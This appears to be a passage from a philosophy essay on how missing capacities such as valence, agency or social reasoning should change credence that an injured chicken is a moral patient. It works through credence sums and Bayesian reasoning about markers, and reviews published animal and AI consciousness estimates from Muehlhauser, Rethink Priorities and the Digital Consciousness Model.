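Ordinary people also seem to connect moral standing more closely with feeling than with complex abilities. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, surveyed 1,255 people aged 18 to 74 in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, recruited through the online platform Toloka. The study compared the moral standing participants gave various entities with the mental capacities they thought those entities had, including sentience and agency (the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships). In all six countries, perceived sentience had the strongest relation to moral standing.

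Most earlier evidence came from Western participants, so this result makes it less likely that the connection is just a Western habit of thought. But people who use an online platform may not be typical of their countries, and agency could still matter to people even if sentience matters more.

On its own, the study also can't show whether people care about animals because they think the animals can suffer. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) suggests that people understand moral situations by picturing an agent who acts intentionally and a patient who suffers. If so, someone who already cares about an animal may be quicker to believe it can suffer.

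People's judgements can also depend on factors that are unlikely to ground moral patiency. In four studies, *Cruel nature* found that how harmful people thought an animal was affected how much moral standing they gave it, independently of how intelligent or sensitive to pain they thought it was. But a viper's injuries don't hurt it any less because its bite is dangerous. Surveys can therefore show which capacities people associate with moral standing, but we need arguments to decide whether they are right. The strongest reason to think complex capacities are unnecessary is still the example of babies, not the number of people who agree.

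### The chicken without social reasoning

If the injured chicken lost only its social reasoning, it couldn't work out which birds outranked it, would learn nothing about an unfamiliar bird from watching it fight, and would do nothing when its chicks ate food it knew was bad. It would still learn where the feeder was, prefer mealworms to sawdust and protect a sore leg.

This should hardly change our credence that the chicken is a moral patient, because none of the evidence from painkillers or injuries depended on its understanding of other birds. Similarly, some people can't recognise faces after a stroke, and may not know their own husbands or wives until they hear them speak. This can be distressing and embarrassing, but nobody takes it as a sign that they have stopped feeling.

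The vet should distinguish social reasoning from social feeling. A chick left alone usually gives loud distress calls and calms down when it rejoins other birds. If the injured hen is distressed when alone and settles in company, she still finds company good, even if she keeps getting into fights. If she no longer minds being alone, she may have lost one kind of feeling, and the vet should check whether she has lost others. But some healthy animals live alone by choice, and they can still suffer from injuries.

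Views about degrees of moral status could differ on how much the chicken matters, but these differences give us no reason to doubt that it is a patient. McMahan might say that the chicken matters slightly less if social reasoning is one of the capacities that status depends on. On Kagan's view, its status should fall by less than its abilities have, because it could easily have kept this capacity. On Lloyd's view, its status should not fall at all.

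Losing metacognition might be more serious. If higher-order theories of consciousness are right, a chicken that could no longer represent any of its own mental states would not be conscious. But failing to choose the safe option after a mistake would not show that it had lost this ability entirely. Judging how likely you are to be right is difficult, and a baby that can't do it may still be aware that it is hungry.

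## How to lower credence when a capacity is missing

If a chicken lacks a capacity, how much we should lower our credence that it is a moral patient depends on whether the capacity is a ground of patiency or only a marker (evidence) of it. If it may be a ground, we should lower our credence by roughly the credence we give to views that require it. If it is only a marker, the reduction depends on how much more often non-patients lack it than patients do. The figures for chickens below only illustrate these methods.

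### Adding up the grounds

Suppose you aren't sure what makes a being a moral patient. You can divide your credence among several views so that the shares add up to 1. You then multiply your credence in each view by the chance that the chicken qualifies if that view is right. Your credence that the chicken is a patient is the total:

*C* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ

Here *w*₁ is your credence in view 1, *q*₁ is the chance that the chicken qualifies on view 1, and so on. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) uses a sum of this form to assess whether AI systems are conscious. The views in that sum differ over which level of description matters for consciousness, such as a system's behaviour, its computations or the way it keeps itself alive.

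The table gives an example with five views. "Valence" here means the capacity to feel things as good or bad. We assume that the healthy chicken certainly has valence, agency and social reasoning.

| View | Credence in the view | Healthy | No social reasoning | No agency | No valence | No valence or agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence is enough | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Valence and agency are both required | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
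| Agency is enough | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Social reasoning is enough | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| None of these is enough | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The healthy chicken qualifies on every view but the last, so the credence that it is a moral patient is 0.95. Without agency, it no longer qualifies on the view that agency is enough or on the view that requires both agency and valence. Those two views have a combined credence of 0.35, so the total falls to 0.60.

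The sum works only if at most one of the views can be true, so "Valence is enough" must mean that valence is the only ground. The view that either valence or agency would be enough needs its own row.

The list also has to be complete. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, average over 13 perspectives on consciousness and admit that they have left some out. The right theory may be one that nobody has thought of yet. They decided against adding an "Unknown Theory X" because they didn't know how likely it was or what it would imply about any particular system. The last row of the table has the same problem, because it adds nothing to the chicken's total even though the chicken might be a patient under some unlisted view. But that row holds only 0.05, so the mistake could change any total by at most 0.05.

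Another assumption is that learning about the injury doesn't change your credence in the views. Chandaria and colleagues make a similar assumption, because they think philosophical argument should set these credences, not evidence about the system under assessment. This is sensible, since a chicken's loss of agency isn't evidence about whether agency matters. But your reaction to the result might give you reason to revise your credences. If 0.60 seems far too low for a bird that still hates having its leg pinched, you may have given too much credence to the views that require agency.

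### Why the losses do not add up

In the example, losing valence alone lowers the credence that the chicken is a patient by 0.70, and losing agency alone lowers it by 0.35. These drops add up to 1.05, which is more than the healthy chicken's credence of 0.95. But losing both lowers the credence by only 0.85, to 0.10. The sum is 0.20 too high because it counts the view that requires both capacities twice. On that view, the chicken stops being a patient when it loses either capacity, so losing the other makes no further difference.

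How much losing a capacity lowers credence depends on what else is missing. Losing agency lowers credence by 0.35 for an otherwise healthy chicken, but by only 0.15 for a chicken without valence.

Two missing capacities can also lower credence by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose we gave the 0.20 to the view that either valence or agency is enough. Lacking only valence would then lower credence by 0.50, and lacking only agency would lower it by 0.15, which makes 0.65. Lacking both would lower it by 0.85, because the 0.20 is lost only when both are missing.

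We therefore can't set a fixed penalty for each missing capacity and subtract the penalties from our credence. If a chicken lacks several capacities, we have to check which views of moral patiency it still satisfies.

### Doubts about what the chicken has

So far the chicken has either certainly qualified on a view or certainly not. In practice we may be unsure whether even a healthy chicken has the capacity. The evidence that chickens act for the sake of outcomes is fairly thin, so suppose you are only 60% confident that a healthy one does. Its total is then:

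0.50 + (0.20 × 0.6) + (0.15 × 0.6) + 0.10 = 0.81

A chicken that certainly lacks agency still gets a credence of 0.60, so learning that it lacks agency now lowers the credence by 0.21 instead of 0.35. The drop is smaller if you already doubted that the chicken had the capacity.

The vet may also be unsure of her diagnosis. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the chicken has lost valence and a 20% chance that it is healthy, your credence should be 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.39, compared with 0.25 if the chicken had certainly lost valence.

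Sometimes a view leads to a verdict only through several uncertain steps, as in an example from Long and colleagues about future AI systems. Suppose there is a 25% chance that sentience is enough for moral patiency, a 25% chance that certain computations are enough for sentience, and a 25% chance that some AI systems will soon perform those computations. If these chances are independent, the chance of AI moral patients by this route is only about 2%. With the figures 90%, 50% and 50%, which Long and colleagues consider reasonable, it is 22.5%. They add that other possible grounds, such as agency, might raise the total. Other grounds matter for the chicken too. If it has lost valence, its chance of being a patient because of valence is zero, but in the example its chance by the other routes is still 0.25.

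### Markers and Bayes' rule

To see how much a missing marker should count as evidence, suppose biologists discover a new species of bird. Your credence that its members are moral patients is 0.80, and nobody has yet checked whether they have a certain marker.

The sum is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A credence of 0.80 gives odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule is then:

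new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the bird is a patient ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 90% of patients have the marker and 40% of non-patients do. If the biologists find that the birds lack it, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 60%, or 1/6. The odds fall from 4 to 2/3. To turn the odds into a credence, we divide the odds by one plus the odds, which here gives 0.40.

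If the birds had the marker, the ratio would be 90% divided by 40%, or 2.25. The odds would rise from 4 to 9, and your credence from 0.80 to 0.90. So the marker's absence would lower your credence much more than its presence would raise it.

Finding a rarer marker can raise your credence much more than its absence lowers it. Suppose that 30% of patients have the marker and only 5% of non-patients do. Finding it would multiply the odds by 6 and raise your credence from 0.8 to 0.96. Its absence is weak evidence, because most patients don't have it either. The likelihood ratio for absence is 70% divided by 95%, or about 0.74, so your credence falls only to about 0.75. Impressive abilities, such as passing a difficult test of planning, are often markers of this kind.

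Shiller and colleagues build this difference into their model with two ratings for each feature. "Support" is how many times more common the feature is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones. "Demandingness" is how rarely unconscious systems have it. Finding a feature with moderate support and overwhelming demandingness multiplies the odds of consciousness by 16.5, while its absence multiplies them by 0.69. If a feature has strong support but is strongly undemanding, its presence multiplies the odds by 1.1 and its absence by 0.14.

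### Markers that go together

Suppose the new birds lack another marker, which is also present in 90% of patients and 40% of non-patients. If the two markers are independent among patients and among non-patients, you can multiply the odds by 1/6 again. The odds then fall from 2/3 to 1/9, which is a credence of 0.10.

This is right only if the markers are independent both among patients and among non-patients, meaning that within each group, having one marker makes a being no more or less likely to have the other. If instead a bird that lacks the first marker always lacks the second, whether or not it is a patient, the second absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and your credence stays at 0.40.

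Most real cases are in between. Among creatures that lack the first marker, perhaps half the patients and three quarters of the non-patients also lack the second. The second absence multiplies the odds of patiency by 2/3, so your credence falls from 0.40 to about 0.31.

Shiller and colleagues illustrate the danger of double-counting with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be a little better, but still not as good as two independent reports. Their model treats many related indicators as independent. They accept that this is unrealistic but think the model's structure reduces the problem.

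With an injured chicken, the risk of double-counting is high because one loss can affect many behaviors. A chicken that can't learn will fail to find the new feeder, go on panicking at the fan and keep touching the electric fence. A vet might list these as three worrying signs, but they all come from the same loss. Once she has lowered her credence that the chicken is a moral patient because it can't learn, these behaviors give her no further reason to lower it.

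### Why an injury is different

The healthy chicken has the common marker, so suppose your credence that it is a patient is 0.90. If an injury then destroys the marker, should your credence drop to 0.40, as it would for the new species?

Credence shouldn't fall when we know a marker is missing for a reason that doesn't affect what it was evidence for. If a fire destroys someone's driving licence, we don't start to doubt that she can drive. The licence was good evidence that she had passed her test, and losing the card doesn't change that. We would have reason for doubt only if the fire had hurt her too.

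In terms of Bayes' rule, the damage would have removed the marker whether or not the chicken was still a patient. Once we know about the damage, the loss has a likelihood ratio of 1. The remaining question is whether the same damage reached the ground. If the chance of that is *d*, your credence should be about:

0.90 × (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 5%, this is about 0.86. If *d* is 50%, perhaps because the damage is spread across the brain, it is 0.45. The vet can estimate *d* from where the damage is and what the chicken can still do. If the chicken still rests a sore leg and prefers a place where it has had a painkiller, *d* is probably low.

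Chandaria and colleagues make a similar point with a human example. People with complete locked-in syndrome are awake and conscious, but total paralysis removes every outward sign of consciousness, including speech and eye movement. Because paralysis explains why these signs are missing, their absence gives us little reason to doubt that these people are conscious.

We have no such explanation for the new species, but 0.40 may still be too low. Chandaria and colleagues warn that a likelihood ratio based on humans may not apply to very different creatures. If the 90% figure came from studies of mammals, perhaps only 60% of birds that are patients have the marker. If 40% of non-patients still have it, its absence would multiply the odds by 2/3 instead of 1/6, and your credence would fall only to about 0.73.

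How much we should lower our credence depends more on whether something other than the absence of the ground explains the missing marker than on when the marker was lost. A chick that hatches without the marker because of a known genetic fault is more like the injured chicken than the new species, because the fault explains why the marker is missing. We should lower our credence more for an adult that suddenly loses the marker for no known reason than for one that loses it through a small, well-understood injury.

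None of this helps when the lost capacity is itself a ground. If valence is the only thing that makes a chicken a patient, a chicken that has lost its valence is not a patient, however the loss happened. If a capacity is both a ground and a marker, we need to count both effects. In the table, a chicken without agency gets a credence of 0.60. If there is also a 5% chance that the injury destroyed its valence, which would lower the credence to 0.10, the overall credence is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.58.

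### When something else explains the behaviour

The evidence from the injured chicken's remaining behaviour also needs reassessing. A limp is evidence of pain because animals in pain usually limp and others usually don't. Suppose your credence that a chicken feels pain is 0.50 before you learn how it reacts to a sore leg. If 90% of chickens that feel pain would limp, and 10% of those that don't, seeing it limp multiplies the odds by 9 and raises your credence to 0.90.

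Now suppose the vet discovers a reflex in this chicken's spinal cord that can make it limp even if it feels nothing. If the reflex raises the chance of a limp without pain from 10% to 60%, the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 60%, and your credence should be only 0.60. If it raises that chance to 90%, a limp is equally likely with or without pain, so your credence should return to 0.50.

The credence should not go below 0.50, however, because the discovery removes a reason to believe that the chicken is in pain without providing a reason to believe that it isn't. The fact that a reflex could produce the behavior is not evidence that the chicken feels nothing, though people sometimes treat it that way. A healthy person also has reflexes that pull her hand off a hot stove, and she usually feels the burn as well.

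If every chicken has the reflex, not just the injured bird, then the limps of healthy chickens were weaker evidence than we thought, and we should adjust our view of those chickens too.

For the same reason, Chandaria and colleagues give less weight to human-like talk from AI systems that developers train to produce it.

### Failing to find a capacity

A vet who finds no sign of valence in a chicken may have used a poor test, or one that doesn't suit that chicken, so the chicken may still have valence.

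Suppose 30% of chickens with valence fail her test, and 90% of those without it do. Before the test, she is 90% confident that the injured chicken still has valence. If the chicken fails, the odds that it has valence fall from 9:1 to 3:1, because failure is three times as likely without valence. Her confidence therefore falls to 75%.

She can then use this figure in the sum over grounds. If the chicken is otherwise healthy, her credence that it is a patient should be 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.78. If she had treated the failed test as proof, her credence would have been 0.25. It is generally right to combine the two methods this way, using Bayes' rule to find the chance that the chicken has each ground and the sum to turn those chances into a credence that it is a patient.

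A second failed test would lower her confidence further only if the chicken could fail it for a different reason. If the chicken ignored a mealworm because it was sleepy, she would learn little by offering it another one a minute later.

Chandaria and colleagues distinguish three situations that are easy to confuse:

- The test suits the creature and works as intended, so a pass or a fail is evidence in the usual way.
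- The test suits the creature, but something else could explain a pass, as when a reflex produces a limp.
- The test doesn't suit the creature at all, so its result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing.

A choice between two coloured enclosures isn't a valid test for a chicken that can't learn, so the vet should ignore the result rather than count it against the chicken.

She also shouldn't update her credence on tests that nobody has done. Shiller and colleagues don't update on an indicator when they have no data about it. Similarly, DeGrazia knew of no evidence either way about whether birds trade off harm against other needs. That lack of evidence would count against birds having this capacity only if people had looked properly and found nothing.

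### Less likely to matter, or mattering less

Lower credence and lower moral weight can lead to the same decision. Suppose one chicken has a 0.5 chance of being a moral patient with full weight, and another is certainly a moral patient but its pain counts half as much. If both have equally sore legs and the vet has one painkiller, multiplying credence by weight gives her no reason to prefer either chicken.

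In other situations the difference matters. It would be worth paying for a test that could settle whether the first chicken feels anything, but no result would change the second chicken's weight. The difference also grows with the number of chickens. A thousand chickens that certainly matter half as much count the same as 500 with full weight. But if a thousand chickens share an injury that may remove patiency, very likely either all of them matter or none does. A farmer who ignores them is as likely to be neglecting a thousand patients as to be doing nothing wrong.

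The loss of a capacity can also lead one person to lower their credence that a being is a patient and another to give its interests less weight. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch, 2022) defends the principle that if a being consciously experiences what happens to its interests, those interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a similar being that isn't conscious. It leaves open whether a non-conscious being has any interests that matter. Given evidence that a chicken has lost consciousness, someone who thinks a non-conscious being has no such interests should lower their credence that the chicken is a patient, while someone who thinks it still has a few should mostly just give them less weight.

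We should avoid lowering both our credence that a being is a moral patient and the weight we give its interests for the same reason. Suppose a chicken loses its social reasoning, and we cut our credence from 0.95 to 0.85 because social reasoning might be a ground of patiency. We can't also give its interests less weight just because it might not be a patient, since the 0.85 already reflects that. We would need a separate reason, such as the view that beings with simpler minds have lower status. If the chicken can no longer suffer from losing a fight over rank, fewer things can harm it, but that is no reason to discount its remaining pains.

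### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Nobody knows whether the credence in "agency is enough" should be 0.15, 0.05 or something else, so the calculations largely make guesses look precise. The credences in the example were generous to agency and social reasoning, given how weak the case for either is in an animal as simple as a chicken. If we gave only 0.05 to each of the two views that involve agency, a lack of agency would lower the credence in moral patiency by 0.10 instead of 0.35.

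The figures for markers are also hard to justify, because we can't count how many patients have a marker without already knowing which creatures are patients. Shiller and colleagues have the same problem with consciousness. They can't test their model against known answers, so they check whether it gives sensible results for familiar cases, such as humans and a simple 1960s chatbot. Long and colleagues note that a marker found alongside consciousness in humans may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it in general.

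Still, some conclusions don't depend much on the exact numbers. In the table, losing valence lowers your credence in patiency by your credence in "valence is enough" plus your credence in "both are required". Losing agency lowers it by your credence in "agency is enough" plus the same credence in "both are required". So losing valence lowers it more whenever you think valence is more likely than agency to be enough by itself. Similarly, if non-patients lack a marker more often than patients do, its absence should lower your credence wherever you start. If patients lack it one-sixth as often as non-patients do, a credence of 0.95 would fall to about 0.76 and a credence of 0.50 to about 0.14.

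Shiller and colleagues found something similar with their starting probabilities. They gave every system the same one, partly to make the differences easy to see, and they don't claim it is correct. Changing it altered the final probabilities a great deal, but it generally didn't change the ranking of the systems or whether the evidence raised or lowered their probabilities. They therefore trust comparisons more than the final figures. That is a good policy for the chicken too, because the claim that losing valence matters much more than losing social reasoning is easier to defend than the claim that the chicken has a 0.25 chance of being a patient.

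Numerical credences also help us find out what people disagree about. In one illustration, Chandaria and colleagues keep the assumed evidence about a language model fixed and change only the credence they give to different levels. The model's probability of being conscious goes from about 0.10 to about 0.79, while a healthy human's stays at 1.00 because she has every indicator at every level. Similarly, two people with very different theories of moral patiency might both give a healthy chicken 0.95 and discover how much they disagree only when the chicken loses a capacity.

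### Whether moral uncertainty works like factual uncertainty

The sum over grounds assigns a probability to the moral claim that agency is enough for moral patiency. Long and colleagues say that assigning probabilities to moral views can be useful whether or not ethics is objective, which philosophers dispute. This seems right. Some people would object that ethics is about values, not facts, so we can accept or reject a moral view but can't say how likely it is to be true. But even someone who thinks there are no moral facts can be more confident that she would hold one view than another if she thought about it longer.

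Philosophers also disagree about how the resulting credence should affect what we do. Brian Weatherson has argued that uncertainty about morality, unlike uncertainty about ordinary facts, generally doesn't change what we ought to do. On this view, if a chicken without valence is owed nothing, you do nothing wrong by ignoring it, even if you gave it a 0.25 chance of being a patient. Others suggest acting on whichever moral view you find most likely. In the example, you would then treat a chicken without agency as a full patient and one without valence as owed nothing.

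That last approach seems reckless. You wouldn't drive over a cardboard box that had a one in four chance of containing a cat, even though it was probably empty. Moral mistakes may differ from mistakes about what is in a box, but it is hard to see why the difference should allow you to ignore a chance that large. These disputes are about how to act on a credence, so someone who sides with Weatherson can still accept that 0.25 is the right credence.

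It is also hard in practice to compare how much is at stake on different views. Killing a chicken might be a minor harm on one view and a violation of its rights on another, and there is no obvious scale for comparing the two. This makes it harder to decide how cautious to be, but it doesn't affect the sum, since the only thing needed from each view is whether the chicken is a patient.

Birch argues that there may be no definite answer to be uncertain about when we ask whether an animal is conscious. If a popular kind of materialism is true, he argues, the concept of phenomenal consciousness doesn't clearly pick out one property. It might refer to a neural property that only mammals have, or to a more general way of functioning that birds, fish and octopuses may share. Humans have both, so our own case doesn't settle which one we mean. It could then be neither true nor false that a chicken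 is conscious, and its moral status might be indeterminate too. Birch considers several ways of dealing with this indeterminacy and finds all of them troubling.

If he is right, a credence of 0.50 can't just be the chance that a chicken is a patient, because we also have to allow that there may be no fact either way. Shiller and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks consciousness can be vague might read their results as measuring how determinate it is that a system is conscious. But determinacy is different from probability, and evidence wouldn't always affect the two in the same way. If there is no fact about whether a chicken is a patient, learning more about the chicken can't settle the question.

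On Birch's account, a healthy chicken is a borderline case of consciousness because it has the general way of functioning but not the mammalian property. If an injury destroyed the general way of functioning, the chicken would have neither property and would definitely not be conscious.

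## How published estimates treat missing capacities

Several researchers have estimated the probability that real animals are conscious, or how intensely they can feel. They compared species rather than injured and healthy chickens, but they still had to decide what to do when an animal lacks a capacity or nobody knows whether it has one.

### Muehlhauser's four factors

Luke Muehlhauser wrote his 2017 report for Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, to help it decide which animals its grants should aim to benefit. No theory of consciousness convinced him, so he tried to estimate probabilities without relying on one. He made intuitive guesses about several species, then asked himself what was driving them, and came up with four factors:

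- how long ago the species' ancestors split from ours;
- how similar its brain is to a human brain;
- how sophisticated its behaviour seems;
- how many neurons it has.

The first two are relevant because humans are the creatures we know to be conscious, so an animal more like us is a better candidate for consciousness. A brain with more neurons probably performs a greater variety of computations, some of which might be conscious.

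Muehlhauser includes behaviour for two reasons. First, simple protective movements often happen unconsciously in humans, but he knew of no case of unconscious long-term logical planning. Second, he gives every theory of consciousness a little credence. On some theories, consciousness requires only simple abilities, while on others it also requires long-term memory or control over attention, so an animal with both kinds of ability is conscious on more theories. This second reason resembles the sum over views of moral patiency, since an animal that lacks an ability gets no credence from the theories that require it.

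These are his ratings and probabilities for four kinds of animal. Some of the neuron counts are rough guesses.

| | Split from our ancestors (million years ago) | Brain similarity | Sophistication | Neurons | Conscious | Conscious in a way he cares about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 97 | Moderate to high | Low | 10 billion | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 312 | Low to moderate | Low | 221 million | 70% | 80% |
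| Rainbow trout | 453 | Low | Low | 12 million | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit flies | 797 | Very low | Very low | 120,000 | 10% | 25% |

The last column is usually higher because he suspects that the kind of consciousness he cares about is slightly broader than the kind we define by pointing to human examples.

No formula connects the ratings to the probabilities. Muehlhauser had hoped to find a good reason to draw a line somewhere, for instance between animals with a cortex and those without one, but found none, so his probabilities fall gradually from one species to the next. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy began to look into grants for fish, which humans kill in much greater numbers than chickens.

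When Muehlhauser is unsure, he moves his estimate towards 50%. He says this is why readers may find his figure for chimpanzees (85%) surprisingly low and his figure for crabs (7%) surprisingly high. A lack of evidence therefore lowers his estimate for some animals and raises it for others.

He warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He calls them "made-up", says his report doesn't argue for them, and has no evidence that things he considers 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. He isn't sure that anyone should act on them. He published them partly because it is easier to disagree with a number than with a vague impression. That is a good reason, but two people could agree about all four factors and still give a chicken very different probabilities, and the method wouldn't show which of them was wrong.

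### Counting traits

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked how intensely different animals can feel good or bad. It defines an animal's "welfare range" as the gap between the best and worst states the animal can be in, and sets the human range at 1. The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes.

Nobody can directly compare the intensity of feelings in different species, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. According to the main theories they considered, pleasure and pain help an animal represent what is good for it, compare its options or learn. They listed more than 90 traits that might be connected with these functions, such as parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and the ability to stop a response that no longer brings a reward. They then searched the scientific literature for evidence of each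 trait in 11 farmed species.

Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* explains how they graded the evidence:

| Grade | Credence that the species has the trait |
|---|---|
| Likely no | 0–25% |
| Lean no | Above 25% but below 50% |
| Unknown | 50% |
| Lean yes | Above 50% and up to 75% |
| Likely yes | Above 75% |

The grades depend on the reviewers as well as the animals. At first, honey bees got "lean yes" for working out that if A beats B and B beats C then A beats C, but pigs got "lean no". The team found that the reviewers had held pigs to a higher standard, and changed the pigs' grade to "lean yes".

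The team combined the grades using several models, then adjusted the results for the probability that each species is sentient. It also allowed for the possibility that some animals have more experience per second than humans do, based on how fast a light must flicker to look steady to them. The median estimate for chickens was 0.332, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th percentile of 0.869, more than 400 times as large.

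A missing trait can lower a chicken's figure twice, because some traits, such as the ability to make trade-offs, are used as evidence both that an animal is sentient and that it has a wide welfare range. This is double-counting unless the trait is evidence of how strongly the animal feels as well as whether it feels at all.

The team graded a trait "unknown" by default when no study addressed it fairly directly. In the final figures, it treated missing data as evidence against sentience and for a bigger gap between the animal and humans. The team mentions this to show that it didn't favour animals, but the method also means that an animal can score low because few people have studied it. The team suspects that this largely explains why carp (0.089) and salmon (0.056) score lower than chickens. Salmon also score lower than bees (0.071), which the team finds implausible.

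Another problem biases the estimates in the opposite direction. The literature rarely contains evidence that an animal lacks a trait, although many animals must lack some of the more demanding ones. Rethink Priorities accepts that this probably makes its estimates too high, but says it isn't clear how much to reduce them. We have no reason to think that the two problems cancel out.

The result for chickens also depends on which models one uses. The team built several models that it then left out, including the "equality model", which gives all sentient animals the same welfare range. It excluded that model because critics could accuse the team of biasing the results in favour of animals, and another because too much data was missing. It also declined to rely on neuron counts alone. By Muehlhauser's figures, a chicken has about 0.003 times as many neurons as a human, so its welfare range would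 be about 0.003 if welfare ranges were proportional to neuron counts. On the equality model it would be 1, nearly 400 times as large.

*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives results with neuron counts included alongside the other models. Including them lowers the median for chickens only from 0.332 to 0.327. This small change offers little reassurance, because adding one very low estimate to several higher ones usually doesn't move the median much. If the neuron count model were right, 0.327 would still be about a hundred times too high.

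### Whether a chicken's pain could be nearly as bad as ours

Rethink Priorities is 65% confident that humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other, assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient. A welfare range measures how intense an animal's feelings can be at a given moment. A figure of 0.332 for chickens therefore doesn't mean that three chickens matter as much as one person, because a person usually lives much longer. In the team's example, an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80.

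Some critics reject hedonism. If friendship and achievement benefit people apart from the feelings they produce, humans may have more to gain and lose than the estimates suggest. Rethink Priorities replies that this might reduce the animals' figures by about two thirds but not by much more, because feelings are an important part of welfare on most theories. For chickens, that would lower the estimate from 0.332 to about 0.11 of the human range.

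A more serious worry is that the traits may have little to do with how intense pain is. A newborn baby would fail most of the tests, since it can't look after young or work out who outranks whom, but this is no reason to think its pain is mild. If a baby can lack most of the traits and still feel severe pain, counting traits is a poor way to estimate how much pain a chicken can feel. The chicken's real range could be higher or lower than the count suggests.

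Rethink Priorities replies that each trait is relevant on some version of hedonism or some theory of valence, and that including too many traits is better than including too few when there is no independent way to check the results. This justifies including a trait but not giving it any particular weight.

The grades also don't show the degree to which a species has a capacity. A hen that cares for her chicks for several weeks gets a "yes" for parental care, as does a human who raises a child for eighteen years. The team admits this limitation but sees no way to measure such differences without building in a bias towards humans. This may make animals look more like us than they are.

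Rethink Priorities also argues that we shouldn't reject its results just because they are counterintuitive, since we have little reason to trust our intuitions about how much animals can feel. The argument is fair, but it doesn't support any particular number. The team calls its estimates "placeholders", which seems right. They are a good reason not to assume that a chicken's worst pain is a thousandth as bad as ours, but only a weak reason to believe that it is a third as bad.

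The dispute over how to weight the models has continued. A comment on *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration* quotes a later book by Bob Fischer, who wrote up the trait table. He gives 30% of the weight to a model based on neurophysiology, 10% to the equality model and 60% to a simple additive model. The commenter objects that people guess such weights without considering how large the models' outputs are. For example, the equality model gives every sentient animal a range of 1, so a 10% weight adds 0.1 to the average. A sentient chicken's average could therefore never fall below 0.1, however many capacities it had lost.

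### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller and colleagues, most of whom work at Rethink Priorities, use Bayes' rule instead of a count. Their model starts by giving every system a 1/6 probability of being conscious, then updates this probability using 206 indicators, such as whether the system has consistent preferences. These indicators are evidence of 20 broader features, such as agency and self-modelling, and each of the 13 perspectives gives weight to a different set of features. If experts think there is an 80% chance that a chicken has an indicator, the indicator is present in 80% of the simulations.

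The team applied the model to humans, chickens, 2024 language models, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. These are the published results, with each perspective weighted equally.

| | Effect of all the evidence on the odds of consciousness | Overall probability | Lowest perspective | Highest perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | × 28.33 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Chickens | × 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
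| 2024 language models | × 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| ELIZA | × 0.05 | 0.006 | Not stated | 0.03 |

When the team weighted the perspectives by how plausible 13 experts found them, the figure for chickens rose only to 0.49.

How much a missing feature lowers the probability of consciousness depends on the perspective. On the "biological analogy" perspective, for example, consciousness is associated with similarity to living organisms. Having this similarity multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45, and lacking it multiplies them by about 0.1. From a starting probability of 1/6, lacking it would by itself reduce the probability to about 0.02. This matches the published figure for language models on this perspective, although other features also affect that figure. On the "cognitive complexity" perspective, biology has no effect. The probability depends on complexity, intelligence,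 language and the ability to represent things, so language models get 0.57, more than chickens.

Chickens score highest on "embodied agency", which is based on having a body, being an organism and pursuing goals. They score lowest on the higher-order perspective, at 0.20, and nearly as low on attention schema theory, in which consciousness comes from the brain's model of its own attention. Both rely heavily on self-modelling, and researchers disagree about whether animals such as chickens can keep track of their own mental states. Self-modelling has the same factors on the higher-order perspective, 45 and 0.1, as biological similarity has on the biological perspective, so better evidence about this one capacity could greatly raise or lower the higher-order estimate.

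Shiller and colleagues think it is too early to treat any observable indicator as strictly necessary for consciousness, so in their model a missing feature can lower the odds but never reduce them to zero. The model also can't represent a theory on which two features count only in combination. These simplifications are sensible for comparing chickens with chatbots, but less suitable for an animal that has lost one feature that might matter more than all the others.

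The evidence about chickens is also thin, because only two experts completed the chicken survey. With a prior of 1/2 instead of 1/6, multiplying the odds by 4.6 would give chickens a probability of about 0.82 instead of 0.47. The team explains in the discussion of *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* that it chose 1/6 early on, but would probably have reconsidered if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had been very implausible. The figure for chickens was therefore partly a check on the model, which makes it weaker as independent evidence about chickens.

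The results for language models are dated because they exclude later systems that work through problems step by step before answering. In August 2026, an article in *The Economist* used the same indicators with newer data and a revised way of calibrating the model.

### What each method does with ignorance

Suppose biologists discover a bird species whose behaviour nobody has studied. Muehlhauser could use its ancestry and brain, and his uncertainty about the rest would pull his estimate towards 50%. Shiller and colleagues would update on what they knew about its biology and skip the behavioural indicators. Rethink Priorities' method would give the bird a low welfare range, because most of its traits would be unknown and the team counts missing data against an animal.

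Skipping the indicators seems the best of these rules, because tests that nobody has done tell us nothing about the bird.

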